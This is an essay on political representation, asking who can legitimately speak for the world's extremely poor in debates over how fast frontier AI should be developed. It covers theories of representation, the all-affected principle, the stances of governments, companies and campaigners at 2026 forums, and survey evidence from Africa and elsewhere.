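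Even an enormous weight on the worst-off would only bring the answer close to the break-even point for them alone, which is 4% in the top row and 16% in the bottom row. So prioritarians with identical values could reasonably take opposite sides on the pace of AI.

The triple weight is also a simplification. Prioritarians give weight according to how badly off a person is, and a catastrophe could make a rich person very badly off. If it took someone from 80 to 0 on a scale of well-being, the last 10 points of that fall would matter as much as a poor person's fall from 10 to 0. Including this effect gives the loss more weight and lowers every figure in the last column.

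### Accepting risks on behalf of other people

If a good survey found that most adults in poor countries wanted faster frontier AI development and accepted its dangers, that would deserve weight as an expression of what they want, even if they had misjudged the benefits. How much weight it deserved would depend on who else was exposed to the risk.

People have a strong claim to decide about risks to themselves. If a man in Kano wants to ask a chatbot about his chest pain, knowing that it makes mistakes, outsiders need a very good reason to stop him. His claim is a weaker objection to slowing the development of frontier AI, because he could keep using the chatbot he has. Similarly, a patient's right to refuse a treatment doesn't include a right to have a company develop a new one faster, especially if the work endangers other people.

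Majorities often accept risks on behalf of minorities. A government may build a dam above a town even though some residents object. People usually put up with such decisions because the objectors had a vote, the government can compensate them, and a later government can drain the reservoir. Governments could also compensate people who lose their jobs because of faster AI development, though many governments in poor countries would struggle to pay. Compensation would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

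Delay also harms people who can never be compensated. If a malaria vaccine arrives in 2033 instead of 2031, the children it would have saved in those two years die without having agreed to wait. A rule against imposing any risk of death without unanimous consent would therefore forbid both acceleration and delay. Choosing between them requires comparing the size of the two risks, and a majority's willingness to accept one of them is not enough to show which is larger.

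Children under 15 make up 46% of the world's extremely poor people. If 70% of the others wanted faster AI development, they would be only about 38% of all extremely poor people. Parents can accept risks for their children, such as surgery, but they are supposed to do so for the child's good, not just because they would accept the same risk for themselves. So for children, an adult majority's wishes matter mainly as evidence of what would benefit them, and that evidence is only as good as the adults' knowledge of what AI will do.

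Similarly, a majority in Nigeria could accept risks for Nigeria, within limits, but has no authority to accept them for Tanzania. By the same reasoning, the 64% of Americans who told pollsters in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast can't waive a Nigerian's interest in a cure. Americans have far more influence over the pace of AI, and therefore over the risks other people face, because many of the leading laboratories are in the United States, but those people haven't consented to that influence.

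## What entitles someone to speak for the world's poorest

Very few extremely poor people will ever address a parliament or the board of an AI company, so decision-makers usually hear about poor people's wishes from somebody else. Political philosophers have long asked what gives a person the right to speak for others, first with members of parliament in mind and more recently with charities, campaigners and celebrities.

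### Four ways to represent people

Most discussions start from *The Concept of Representation*, a 1967 book by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. In her view, to represent people is to make them present in a decision when they are not literally there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the forms of representation she distinguished. Leaving aside symbols, such as a king who stands for a nation, they come down to four things:

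- Authorisation: the group chose the speaker, for example in an election.
- Accountability: the group can remove or punish the speaker.
- Resemblance: the speaker shares the group's characteristics or experiences.
- Acting in the group's interest: the speaker promotes what is good for the group.

A speaker can have some of these qualifications and lack others. A landlord's son who wins a poor rural seat has the voters' authorisation, and they can vote him out, but he has never been hungry and may side with the landlords. A doctor who runs a clinic in the same district may do far more for the voters, though they did not elect her.

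Pitkin put most weight on acting in people's interest, but added that the representative must do so "in a manner responsive to them". A representative can use their own judgement, as long as the people concerned are able to object and usually have no reason to. Suppose an economist correctly works out that slower frontier development would be better for landless labourers in Bihar, but has never asked any of them. She may help them a great deal by publishing the result, but on Pitkin's account she doesn't represent them, because nothing they could say would change what she does.

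A spokesperson's resemblance to the people they speak for is easy to overrate. A Nairobi entrepreneur at a conference in Geneva shares a nationality with a herder in northern Kenya, but not the herder's poverty. Pitkin thought voters should choose representatives for what they do, and she objected that a focus on resemblance leaves no room for accountability. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge defends resemblance in some circumstances, such as when a group distrusts outsiders or has not yet fully worked out its interests. Many poor people have only just heard of AI, so they probably have not fully worked out their interests in it. Someone who has lived on $2 a day may notice effects of a new system that a well-meaning outsider would miss.

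### Why elections often fail the worst-off

Elections usually authorise leaders to speak for people and hold them accountable, but some of the world's poorest live under rulers who never face one. In Sudan, for example, army officers took power in a coup in 2021. Other governments hold regular elections but use state money to campaign, harass their opponents and keep them off the air, so people can vote without having any real chance of removing the government.

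Fair elections can also fail to represent the extremely poor. Children, who make up almost half of the extremely poor, can't vote. In middle-income countries, extremely poor people are often a small minority. If 5% of a country's voters are extremely poor and spread evenly across its constituencies, a party can win every seat without any of their votes.

Montanaro points out in *Who Elected Oxfam?* that a vote also conveys very little about any single issue. A labourer who votes for a candidate because of fertiliser prices has formally authorised that candidate to speak for her on everything. But the candidate has learned nothing about what she thinks of AI, and she may not have a view yet.

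Even if Mozambique were a perfect democracy, its citizens would have only an indirect say over the pace of AI, because most of the leading laboratories operate under the laws of the United States and China, where Mozambicans can't vote.

### "The global poor cannot afford a pause"

The political theorist Michael Saward thinks the focus on elections is too narrow. *The Representative Claim* (2006) describes representation as a stream of claims to stand for somebody, which listeners may accept or reject. Elected politicians make such claims, and so do rock stars and protesters.

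For example, an AI company executive might tell a US Senate committee that "the global poor cannot afford a pause". The table shows the parts of this claim in Saward's terms.

| Part | What it means | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whoever puts the claim forward | The executive |
| Subject | Whoever or whatever is supposed to stand for the group | The executive, or a poll of Nigerians that the executive cites |
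| Object | The picture of the group | Poor people who need better AI soon and lose by every month of delay |
| Audience | The people the claim is meant to persuade | The senators |

Anyone who says that "the global poor cannot afford a pause" in AI implies that hundreds of millions of people share one interest. The claim is about what would be good for them, which a poll showing that people are excited about AI can't establish. It is also ambiguous, because "a pause" could mean a halt to frontier development or to diffusion. Anyone who says the opposite, that "the global poor will pay for Silicon Valley's recklessness", also assigns one interest to everybody and assumes they know what it is.

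Saward's scheme has a fifth part, the referent, meaning the actual people rather than the picture of them. *Making representations* calls this unnecessary, because people can dispute rival pictures of a group without appealing to anything beyond those pictures. For the worst-off, the referent seems worth keeping. The 811 million people in extreme poverty exist whatever the senators hear, and a good survey of them could show that the executive's picture was wrong. The survey would also be a picture, shaped by whoever wrote the questions, but it could still be more accurate than the executive's.

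When politicians describe their own voters, the voters can answer back. Saward calls this "reading back" and gives the retort "who are you to tell me what I want?" Before Britain's 2005 election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and Saward judged that the election result did not support him. The extremely poor have no such opportunity in the Senate example, because they are not the audience and most of them will never learn that anyone made a claim about them. A false claim could therefore go uncorrected for years.

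In *What's going on in representation*, Saward recommends asking above all what the people described think of the claim and whether they have had a chance to make a different one, neither of which we could learn from the senators' applause.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that people become informal representatives when an audience treats them as such, whether or not they agree or even know. For example, a programmer from Lagos might answer a journalist's question about pausing AI and find her answer printed the next day as "the African view". Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom audiences keep treating as spokespersons despite their repeated protests.

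### Speakers whom nobody elected

In 2000 *The Economist* asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" The charity had become so influential on debt relief that governments and firms were involving it in designing their policies. The magazine also warned that if activists forced factories in poor countries to adopt higher labour standards, the factories might move elsewhere, and the workers who lost their jobs would have no way to dismiss the activists.

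Montanaro takes seriously the question of who elected those who speak for others, but she doesn't think the answer "nobody" settles whether they are entitled to do so. She calls people and organisations that claim to speak for others without an election or public office "self-appointed representatives". To assess them, she distinguishes the people a speaker claims to represent from the people who can actually authorise the speaker and demand an explanation. The singer Bono, for example, claims to represent Africans who suffer from poverty and disease, but the people who authorise him are the members of his organisation, ONE, which claimed to have more than 7 million members in 2016. If few of those members are poor Africans, his representation of Africans is not recognisably democratic.

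Montanaro accepts that a group may benefit from a representative it hasn't authorised, and perhaps can't authorise. Her example is the commitment by the G8 group of rich countries to double their funding to African countries to fight poverty and disease. But she wants extra caution about the effects of such representation.

The same distinction is useful for claims about AI. Companies that speak for the poor answer to their shareholders, and campaign groups answer to their donors, whichever side they take. Montanaro thinks we should hold such speakers to the obligations of a representative. Otherwise, their loyalty may shift towards their funders.

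Rubenstein (2015), in *Between Samaritans and states*, places international aid charities halfway between a good Samaritan and a government. A Samaritan who helps an injured traveller needs to consult only the traveller, while a government that runs a country's hospitals should answer to the whole population. A charity that runs most of the clinics in a district has some of a government's power there, but the patients can't vote it out.

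Rubenstein argues that these charities regularly have to make deep moral compromises and should choose among them mainly by their overall consequences, including those too vague for a precise cost-benefit analysis. By that standard, a charity's stand on the pace of AI is judged mainly by its effects on poor people.

Results are much more useful for judging people who speak about mosquito nets than people who speak about the pace of AI. A charity can hand out nets, count the malaria cases and change course if the nets don't work. The effects of faster frontier development may take many years to appear, and a catastrophe could leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Because it is hard to check afterwards whether speakers on AI were right, it matters more whether they consulted the people they speak for beforehand.

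### The problem of speaking for others

Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. The worry can be put in four steps:

1. Anyone who speaks for other people has to describe their needs, goals and situation.
2. That description is partly the speaker's own work, because the speaker decides what to put in and what to leave out.
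3. A speaker's social position affects both what they notice and how readily listeners believe them.
4. So when a privileged person speaks for poor people, listeners may take the speaker's version as the truth and pay less attention to poor people themselves.

For example, a philanthropist might tell a summit that smallholder farmers want AI advice on their crops. That may be true, but if some farmers had attended, they might have spent the whole session discussing who owns their land.

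Some feminists concluded that people should speak only for themselves. Alcoff doesn't accept this as a general rule, because keeping quiet also affects others and can leave an injustice unopposed. She asks speakers to examine why they want to speak and how their position influences what they say, to take responsibility for their words, and to consider how those words affect the people concerned.

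The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak is more pessimistic. *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (Spivak, 1988) is about "the subaltern", people cut off from almost every route by which others get a hearing. Spivak distinguishes two meanings of "represent": to act as someone's proxy, as a lawyer does, and to portray someone, as a painter does. She argues that a proxy always relies on some portrayal. Intellectuals who say that the oppressed speak for themselves, and claim only to pass the message on, are therefore hiding their own portrayal of the oppressed. When subaltern people do try to speak, she argues, listeners fit their words into a story they already believe and miss what the speakers meant.

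Spivak's main example is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926. She belonged to a group fighting for Indian independence and had been unable to carry out a political killing. She waited until she was menstruating so that nobody could blame her death on an illicit pregnancy. Her family still came to attribute it to a love affair. In *Critique of Postcolonial Reason*, Spivak explains that she wrote "the subaltern cannot speak" in despair because, within fifty years, Bhaduri's attempt to communicate had failed even among the women of her own family.

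Spivak's point is about listening, since Bhaduri clearly had something to say. A similar problem can arise with survey answers. In 2021, most Tanzanians surveyed said AI would mostly do harm, but the question did not cover their reasons, so campaigners on either side can supply their own.

A strong objection to outsiders keeping quiet for these reasons is that the poorest would then have no advocate at all, while companies and richer voters would go on speaking for themselves. Montanaro observes that being unrepresented can also harm a group, because decision-makers then misunderstand or neglect its interests. Spivak didn't recommend silence either, and she ends her essay by insisting that intellectuals still have a task.

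The objection shows that the poor need some advocate, but not that any particular advocate is a good one. Salkin lists circumstances in which an outsider can reasonably speak for a group, including when a forum excludes its members, when speaking would put them in danger, and when they have asked the outsider to do it. An Afghan woman who studies in secret with a chatbot could be risking her safety by giving evidence in public, so somebody else may have to describe her situation. But many farm labourers in India have a telephone and could tell an interviewer what they think, so they may seem to have no voice only because nobody has called them.

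### A say for everyone affected

Choosing a spokesperson for a group assumes that the group is entitled to a say. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl in 1970.

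Their illustration comes from *Termination Shock*, a novel by Neal Stephenson. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. Under the all-affected principle, people everywhere should have a say in the project, even if every voter in the United States supports him.

Decisions about the pace of frontier AI are made in a few places but could affect people everywhere. If everyone a decision could affect should have a say in it, a farmer in Mozambique has a claim to influence both a decision to slow down and a decision not to. A rival principle would give a say only to people who are subject to a government's laws, so the farmer would have no claim to influence American AI policy, even if it could kill her.

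A common objection to the all-affected principle is that nobody can tell who is affected until they know what will be decided. Faster AI development may barely affect a village without electricity if it leads only to better chatbots, but it would affect everyone if it led to a catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Goodin's answer is to include everyone a decision might possibly affect, which in practice means almost everyone in the world for almost every decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but argues that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of showing which group should take which decision. This is a problem for local decisions such as a city's parking rules, but much less of one for the pace of AI, which plausibly puts the whole world at risk.

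*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that people who use the principle to defend global democracy don't explain what is wrong with being affected. A new bakery can ruin the old one across the street, but few people think the old baker should have a vote on whether it opens. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, bases the claim to a say on essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A technology that might transform or end people's lives would presumably affect those interests in a way that competition from a new bakery would not.

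The principle also leaves open how much influence each person should get when some have more at stake. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss several rules, including one that makes a person's voting weight proportional to how much the decision affects them. Suppose that 10 of 100 voters are extremely poor. With equal votes, they have 10% of the influence. If each has three times as much at stake as each other voter, the proportional rule gives them 30 of 120 votes, or 25%. They reach half only if each has nine times as much at stake.

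Weighting people's votes by how much AI will affect them requires an estimate of what AI will do for the poor, which is what the two sides disagree about. Someone who expects AI to transform healthcare in poor countries would give the poorest people's votes a lot of weight, while someone who expects it not to reach them would give their votes little, unless missing out on the benefits counts as being affected.

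Under another rule, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, everyone gets the same total voting power and can divide it between decisions as they like. This avoids the need to measure the stakes. But a mother worried about food prices and the nearest clinic might reasonably use all her votes on those, and have no say over a technology that could kill her children.

A worldwide vote on AI is very unlikely. Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who already have the vote tend to resist extending it, because new voters dilute their power. In Britain, middle-class people who gained the vote in the 1832 reform did not then help workers win it.

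Fung and Gray describe weaker forms of influence, including a right to speak in official deliberations and a duty for decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. An American regulator, for instance, might have to publish an estimate of how a faster or slower schedule for AI would affect people in low-income countries, and hear from some of them before deciding. An opinion poll gives people less influence, because someone else chooses the questions and no decision-maker has to respond to the answers.

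Americans and Germans would be affected too, so under the principle the extremely poor would not make the decision alone. Even a unanimous wish among them would be one consideration among several.

### Four tests for anyone who claims to speak for the poorest

These ideas suggest four questions to put to any claimant, whether a minister, a company, a charity or a researcher:

1. Authorisation: did the people concerned choose this speaker, and did they have AI in mind when they did? Winning an election counts for something even if AI never came up in the campaign. An invitation to a summit doesn't count, because it comes from the audience.
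2. Accountability: what can those people do if the speaker gets it wrong? They may be able to vote the speaker out, or at least demand an explanation in a language they understand. Charities and companies can lose money, members or their reputation, but extremely poor people rarely control any of these.
3. Knowledge: how does the speaker know what the group thinks? Good answers include a survey that reached people who are offline and reported how many had no opinion, or long discussions with people who live in extreme poverty.
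4. Conflict of interest: what does the speaker gain if listeners believe the claim? Gains include sales, investment and donations, and also a lighter or heavier set of rules for a competitor.

Authorisation and accountability give a speaker the right to act in people's name, while knowledge and freedom from conflicts of interest make the speaker's account of their views more believable. An elected president of a poor country may have the right to negotiate for its villagers while knowing very little about their opinion of AI. A survey researcher may know that opinion well without having any right to negotiate for them. If the president opposes a pause and a survey finds that most villagers have never heard of AI, the president can still cast the country's vote against one, but can't honestly report that the villagers asked for that vote.

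A conflict of interest makes a speaker's word weak evidence, though the claim may still be true. If a chip company's spokesman tells the Senate that the poor want faster AI, the senators should judge the claim only by the data he brings. A claim that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more trust. If the same spokesman admitted that most poor people had no view on the pace of AI, the senators would have good reason to believe him.

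## Who claims to speak for them in debates over pace

At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said, "One-sixth of humanity is represented by India", according to Voice&Data's *PM Modi unveils global MANAV vision at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Few people have a better formal right than Modi to speak for the poor about AI. Half of the world's extremely poor people live in eight countries, including India, and Indian voters elected his government and can vote it out.

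AI companies, campaigners, researchers, pollsters and the organisers of citizens' forums also claim to speak for poor people, or at least to report what they think. Each does well on some of the four tests (authorisation, accountability, knowledge and conflict of interest) and badly on others. Few have said how fast frontier development should go.

### What governments ask for

Governments at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi (2026) mainly wanted access to AI. Their declaration called for affordable internet connections, training in AI skills and the spread of successful uses from one region to another. Its initiatives were all voluntary, and none concerned the pace of frontier development. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

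The 87 countries on the list of endorsers include the United States and China. Of the eight countries with the most people in extreme poverty, Ethiopia, India, Mozambique and Tanzania are on the list, while the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sudan are not.

The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is a plan for African states to use AI for development, train people and attract investment. It does not address how soon laboratories in places such as California should train their next models. According to RAi UK's *Responsible AI to Enable Flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025), member states are using the strategy as a blueprint for their own. African leaders have since turned to infrastructure. Ndege's *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AI was a central topic when they met in Nairobi in May 2026.

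The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, set out its requests in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for:

- long-term help to build up universities, regulators and research centres
- voluntary funding to pay for this
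- a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships
- better coordination between UN bodies

The bloc also wanted countries to keep the freedom to set their own policies, and said AI governance can't succeed if only the most technologically advanced countries shape it. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) made the same complaint about "a handful of large economies".

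Uruguay delivered the G77's statement in Geneva on behalf of developing countries, although the World Bank classes Uruguay as a high-income country. This doesn't make the statement wrong, since the G77's members had chosen Uruguay to speak for them. But those members are governments, and a labourer in Bihar has at most an indirect say in whom they choose.

Among these documents, only a 2025 statement by the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, comes close to a position on pace. The leaders called for "a prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the mental work people do. They explained "prudent" as ethical research and responsible use, although the word could mean slower development. They also wanted AGI to help speed up economic growth in developing countries. Their main worry was that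 a few actors would control it. A race to AGI among laboratories in many countries would ease that worry and might produce AGI sooner.

In 2026, BRICS foreign ministers reaffirmed their support for the statement, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. That September, the group's leaders said AI presented immense opportunities for growth and sustainable development, according to Zhang's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026).

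Most of what the governments ask for is diffusion of AI, which they could have even if its development slowed. Their requests therefore don't necessarily amount to support for acceleration, though someone could argue that countries wanting more AI would lose out in a slowdown. A slowdown might even help with the G77's central aim of closing the gap in AI capacity, since it could give the countries behind a chance to catch up with the leaders. However, an international agreement limiting large training runs could restrict the freedom to set policy that the G77 wants to protect.

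Some G77 members may also have firm views on pace that the shared text leaves out, so its silence on the subject is not evidence of indifference. A statement on behalf of more than 130 governments can include only what none of them strongly opposes, and China, which joins the G77's statements, has frontier laboratories of its own.

### The UN's Dialogue and its scientific panel

The Global Dialogue included poorer countries. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, along with more than 1,000 companies, charities and other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In April, the G77 had asked for help with travel costs so that representatives of developing countries could take part.

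The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Dialogue that "AI is advancing at runaway speed", according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* (2026). According to IISD, he set out four priorities: safety, red lines (uses or behaviours of AI that governments agree to forbid), capacity and transparency.

The countries did not take up the point about speed, at least not together. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children) and the need for cooperation. A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

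The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, which released its first findings a few days before the Dialogue. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 40 members by country. Seventeen come from countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, including Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda. The panel has members from four of the eight countries where half of the extremely poor live (Ethiopia, India, Nigeria and Pakistan).

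The panel has a much better spread of countries than most groups of AI experts, but some of the members listed under low- and middle-income countries work in rich ones. Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, is a professor in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton. The panel doesn't claim to represent anyone, and its members serve in a personal capacity.

The panel also cannot recommend a pace, because its mandate requires it to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It did conclude that capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Governments could respond by slowing capability gains or speeding up safety work, and the panel leaves that choice to them.

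The panel also said that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time it exists it may be too late. Most governments lack the expertise to assess frontier models. So a minister from a poor country who took a position on pace would often have to rely on someone else's judgement of the technology and a guess about what citizens want.

### Whether African governments carry their citizens' views

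Afrobarometer has the best evidence on how well African governments listen to the poor. It interviewed 50,961 people face to face in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026) reports that 74% wanted to choose their leaders through regular, open and honest elections. About 77% thought elected officials should do what voters demand. But only 17% said members of parliament often or always do their best to listen to ordinary people.

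Afrobarometer also measures "lived poverty" by asking how often people went without food, water, medical care, cooking fuel or a cash income in the past year. Researchers can use this measure to compare the poorest respondents directly with the rest, though it is not the same as living on less than $3 a day.

| Lived poverty | Want leaders chosen by elections | Voted in last national election | Feared violence or intimidation in last campaign | Distrust the election authority |
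|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71% | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| Moderate | 73% | 70% | 21% | 59% |
| Low | 76% | 70% | 14% | 54% |
| None | 79% | 74% | 8% | 47% |

The poorest people say they vote about as often as the best-off, so in this sense they authorise their governments about as much. But they were more than three times as likely to have feared violence or intimidation during the campaign, and they are more likely to distrust election officials.

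The 38 countries include Mozambique, Nigeria and Tanzania, three of the eight countries with the most people in extreme poverty. Only 29% of Mozambicans and 43% of Nigerians called their last election free and fair or nearly so. In Tanzania 84% did, but those interviews took place in 2024, before the election of October 2025, when the government jailed opposition leaders amid reports of manipulation and violence. Tanzanians' opinions may have changed since then.

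People also need to be able to object between elections. *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (Okello, Appiah and Asunka, 2026) reports that 65% of people in the same round of interviews said they felt at least somewhat free to say what they think, down 7 points from a decade earlier. In Nigeria, only half said so.

African governments have public support for a bigger role in world bodies. Afrobarometer's *African insights 2026* (2026) reports that 71% of people across 38 countries want African states to have more influence in bodies such as the UN. The figure was 75% in South Africa (Afrobarometer, *South Africans endorse open trade and greater African voice in international affairs*, 2025) and 80% in Liberia, one of the poorest countries in the survey (Afrobarometer, *Liberians back open trade, call for a stronger African voice*, 2026).

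These citizens have backed their governments' presence in the negotiations, but that does not mean they back a particular position on AI. More than half (56%) think the African Union recognises their country's needs, yet only 13% have heard of its flagship free-trade area. Probably not many more have heard of its AI strategy.

Children have even less of a say. RAi UK cites an international index that found no African country's national AI framework addressed children's rights.

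### Companies and advocates of acceleration

Businesses asked the UN for much the same things as governments did. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) from AfICTA, an alliance of African technology associations, calls for wider adoption of AI, better infrastructure and skills, and "supportive policy conditions". That last phrase could cover light regulation, but the request concerns how companies sell and use AI, not how fast frontier AI advances.

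In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If he is right, many of those lives would be poor people's, because most people who die young of treatable diseases are poor, though he was not writing about them in particular. Nobody chose him to speak for the poor, and his firm invests in AI companies, so his word alone is weak evidence.

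Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more careful in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected AI to speed up medical discovery enormously, but he was less confident that it would bring rapid growth to poor countries, partly because of corruption and weak institutions. His forecast deserves more trust than an unqualified promise because the doubt makes his company's product look less valuable, though a company can also benefit from a reputation for candour.

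Companies know more about the technology than the other groups that claim to speak for these countries. They learn what the next model can do before anyone else, and they can deliver things that charities can't. RAi UK lists investments including $1 billion from Microsoft and its partner G42 for a data centre and cloud services in Kenya, and $1 billion from Google for similar infrastructure in Thailand. The UN panel reports that front-line health workers in places with few resources use AI tools adapted to local languages to provide better care.

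Companies know much less about the people they don't reach. A firm can see what its users in Lagos type into a chatbot, but it has no data on a farmer who has never been online, so its picture of "the poor" leaves out people who are offline, just as an online panel does. RAi UK found that tools often suit communities badly when companies design them for somewhere else, such as products made for Chinese cities but used in rural Africa.

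AI companies are also only weakly accountable to people in these countries. A man in Kano can stop using a chatbot that gives him bad advice, and if enough people do the same, the company will notice. A villager who has never used the chatbot can't put that pressure on the company, even though she would also suffer in any catastrophe the company caused.

Governments and companies also influence each other. Chief executives of big technology companies attended the Delhi summit alongside heads of state, and it ended with a $200 billion boost for AI in India (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). RAi UK says that governments writing AI policy have little reliable evidence and hear a lot of marketing about a race they must not lose. So when a minister from a poor country calls for speed, it can be hard to tell whose view that is.

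### Campaigners for a slowdown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the American advocacy group that also commissioned a poll on a pause, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and there was "strong public buy-in".

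The statement does not specify which public. If it means Americans, then people in Nigeria and Mozambique would have no say in a decision that could kill them or delay their medicine. If it means everyone, nobody could tell whether the condition had been met, because pollsters haven't asked people in the poorest countries about the pace of AI, and the institute's survey covered only Americans.

In an earlier letter, from 2023, the Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause on the largest training runs and argued that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The institute is also unelected, as companies could point out. But it is reasonable to demand more accountability from companies, because they can speed up without asking anyone, while a campaign group has to persuade a government before it can slow anything down.

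The best-known signatories of the 2025 statement came mostly from rich countries, with a few from China. Some campaigners for limits on AI do come from poorer countries. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, presented a call for international red lines on AI at the UN in September 2025 and now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. These red lines would prohibit certain dangerous systems and uses, which could slow some frontier work, but they wouldn't limit the overall pace of AI development.

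Counting signatories from poorer countries would give only a rough idea of whom a petition represents. Even if half the signatories were from Kenya and India, they would all be people who had heard of the petition, had the time and internet access to sign it, and agreed with it. They would be no better a sample of the poor than an online panel. Their signatures could still show that the organisers had talked to people outside their own circle.

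Campaigners usually have less money at stake than companies, but they depend on donors who share their fears, and they would find it awkward to announce that the danger had passed. They may also have a less obvious bias, because most of those who work in London or San Francisco have good doctors, and a few more years without AI-designed drugs would harm them less than it might harm someone in rural Mozambique. They should guard against this bias at least as carefully as investors should guard against being swayed by profits.

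### Researchers and civil society groups in poorer countries

Groups based in poorer countries have taken some of the most critical positions. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes a joint statement issued before the Global Dialogue by two networks of digital rights organisations, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. The networks said that the present model of AI innovation "is not working for the majority", and that communities in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI without any power to shape it.

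The networks want developers to follow the precautionary principle, roughly, avoiding a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. They also want a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of systems that endanger human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a pause might quote both demands, although the moratorium covers particular uses, most of which need no new frontier model. In the same statement, the networks call for a public computing facility so that researchers in developing countries can build their own AI.

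Participants in a Geneva consultation that included the Global Digital Justice Forum made a similar demand. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, they wanted to prohibit or suspend systems incompatible with human rights, and to base those decisions on what affected communities know.

Other researchers want to build more AI. Vukosi Marivate, the South African member of the UN panel, helped found Masakhane, a network of researchers who develop language technology for African languages. People who do this work have good reason to want progress, since a model that works poorly in isiZulu is of little use to many South Africans. In INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), the science academies of the BRICS countries also call AI a transformative tool for development and complain that the ability to build it remains concentrated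 in a few countries and firms.

Researchers in poorer countries disagree about how much to trust AI, but their main dispute with the rich world is over who owns and controls it. Rachel Adams, of the Global Center on AI Governance, is unusual in directly questioning the pace of AI development. Groups based in low-income countries that ask American laboratories to go faster are at least as hard to find as critics like her.

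These groups are closer to the poor than venture capitalists are, but they don't always have much evidence about poor communities. RAi UK, a British research programme, said in 2025 that it knew of few organisations in the Global South that studied AI's effects on communities. It also warned that grassroots groups have to work within local hierarchies, and that challenging these may go against the groups' own interests. A village association run by landowners, for example, might report the landowners' views rather than those of poorer villagers.

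### Whether polls give people a voice

Pollsters claim only to report what people think. George Gallup, founder of the Gallup company, believed this would make democracy work better. In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), he and Saul Rae argued that elections seldom show what voters think on a particular issue, and that between elections politicians hear mostly from organised interests. A good poll would let politicians hear from everyone else, including a farmhand who would never write to a senator.

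George Gallup became famous in 1936 for correctly predicting that Franklin Roosevelt would beat Alf Landon. A magazine, *The Literary Digest*, had predicted a Landon victory from more than two million replies to a postal poll. Many of the names on its mailing list came from telephone directories and car registrations, and during the Depression people with telephones and cars were better off than most. Gallup's sample was far smaller but more balanced. An online poll of Nigerians repeats part of the magazine's mistake, because it leaves out people who aren't online. But Gallup's early samples also left people out. He designed them to match the people who voted, so they included few Black Southerners, whom Southern states kept from voting.

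The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought the problem went deeper than sampling. In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, a lecture from the early 1970s, he argued that polls rest on three false assumptions. All three matter for polls about AI:

1. Everyone can produce an opinion. But about a third of South African adults had never heard of AI in early 2025.
2. All opinions are of equal weight. A poll counts a passing thought about AI the same as the settled view of someone who lost a job to it, and politicians respond more to views that an organised group is ready to defend.
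3. Everyone agrees on which questions are worth asking. In practice, whoever pays for the poll decides. Google's survey asked Nigerians to choose between innovation and protecting industries, when they might rather have discussed the price of electricity.

Bourdieu noted that politicians who once said God was on their side now say public opinion is. He also thought that people who don't answer polls are among the most informative, because their numbers show who feels entitled to a view. Pew found that 26% of Indians gave no answer when asked about their feelings towards AI, which would probably have interested him more than the answers.

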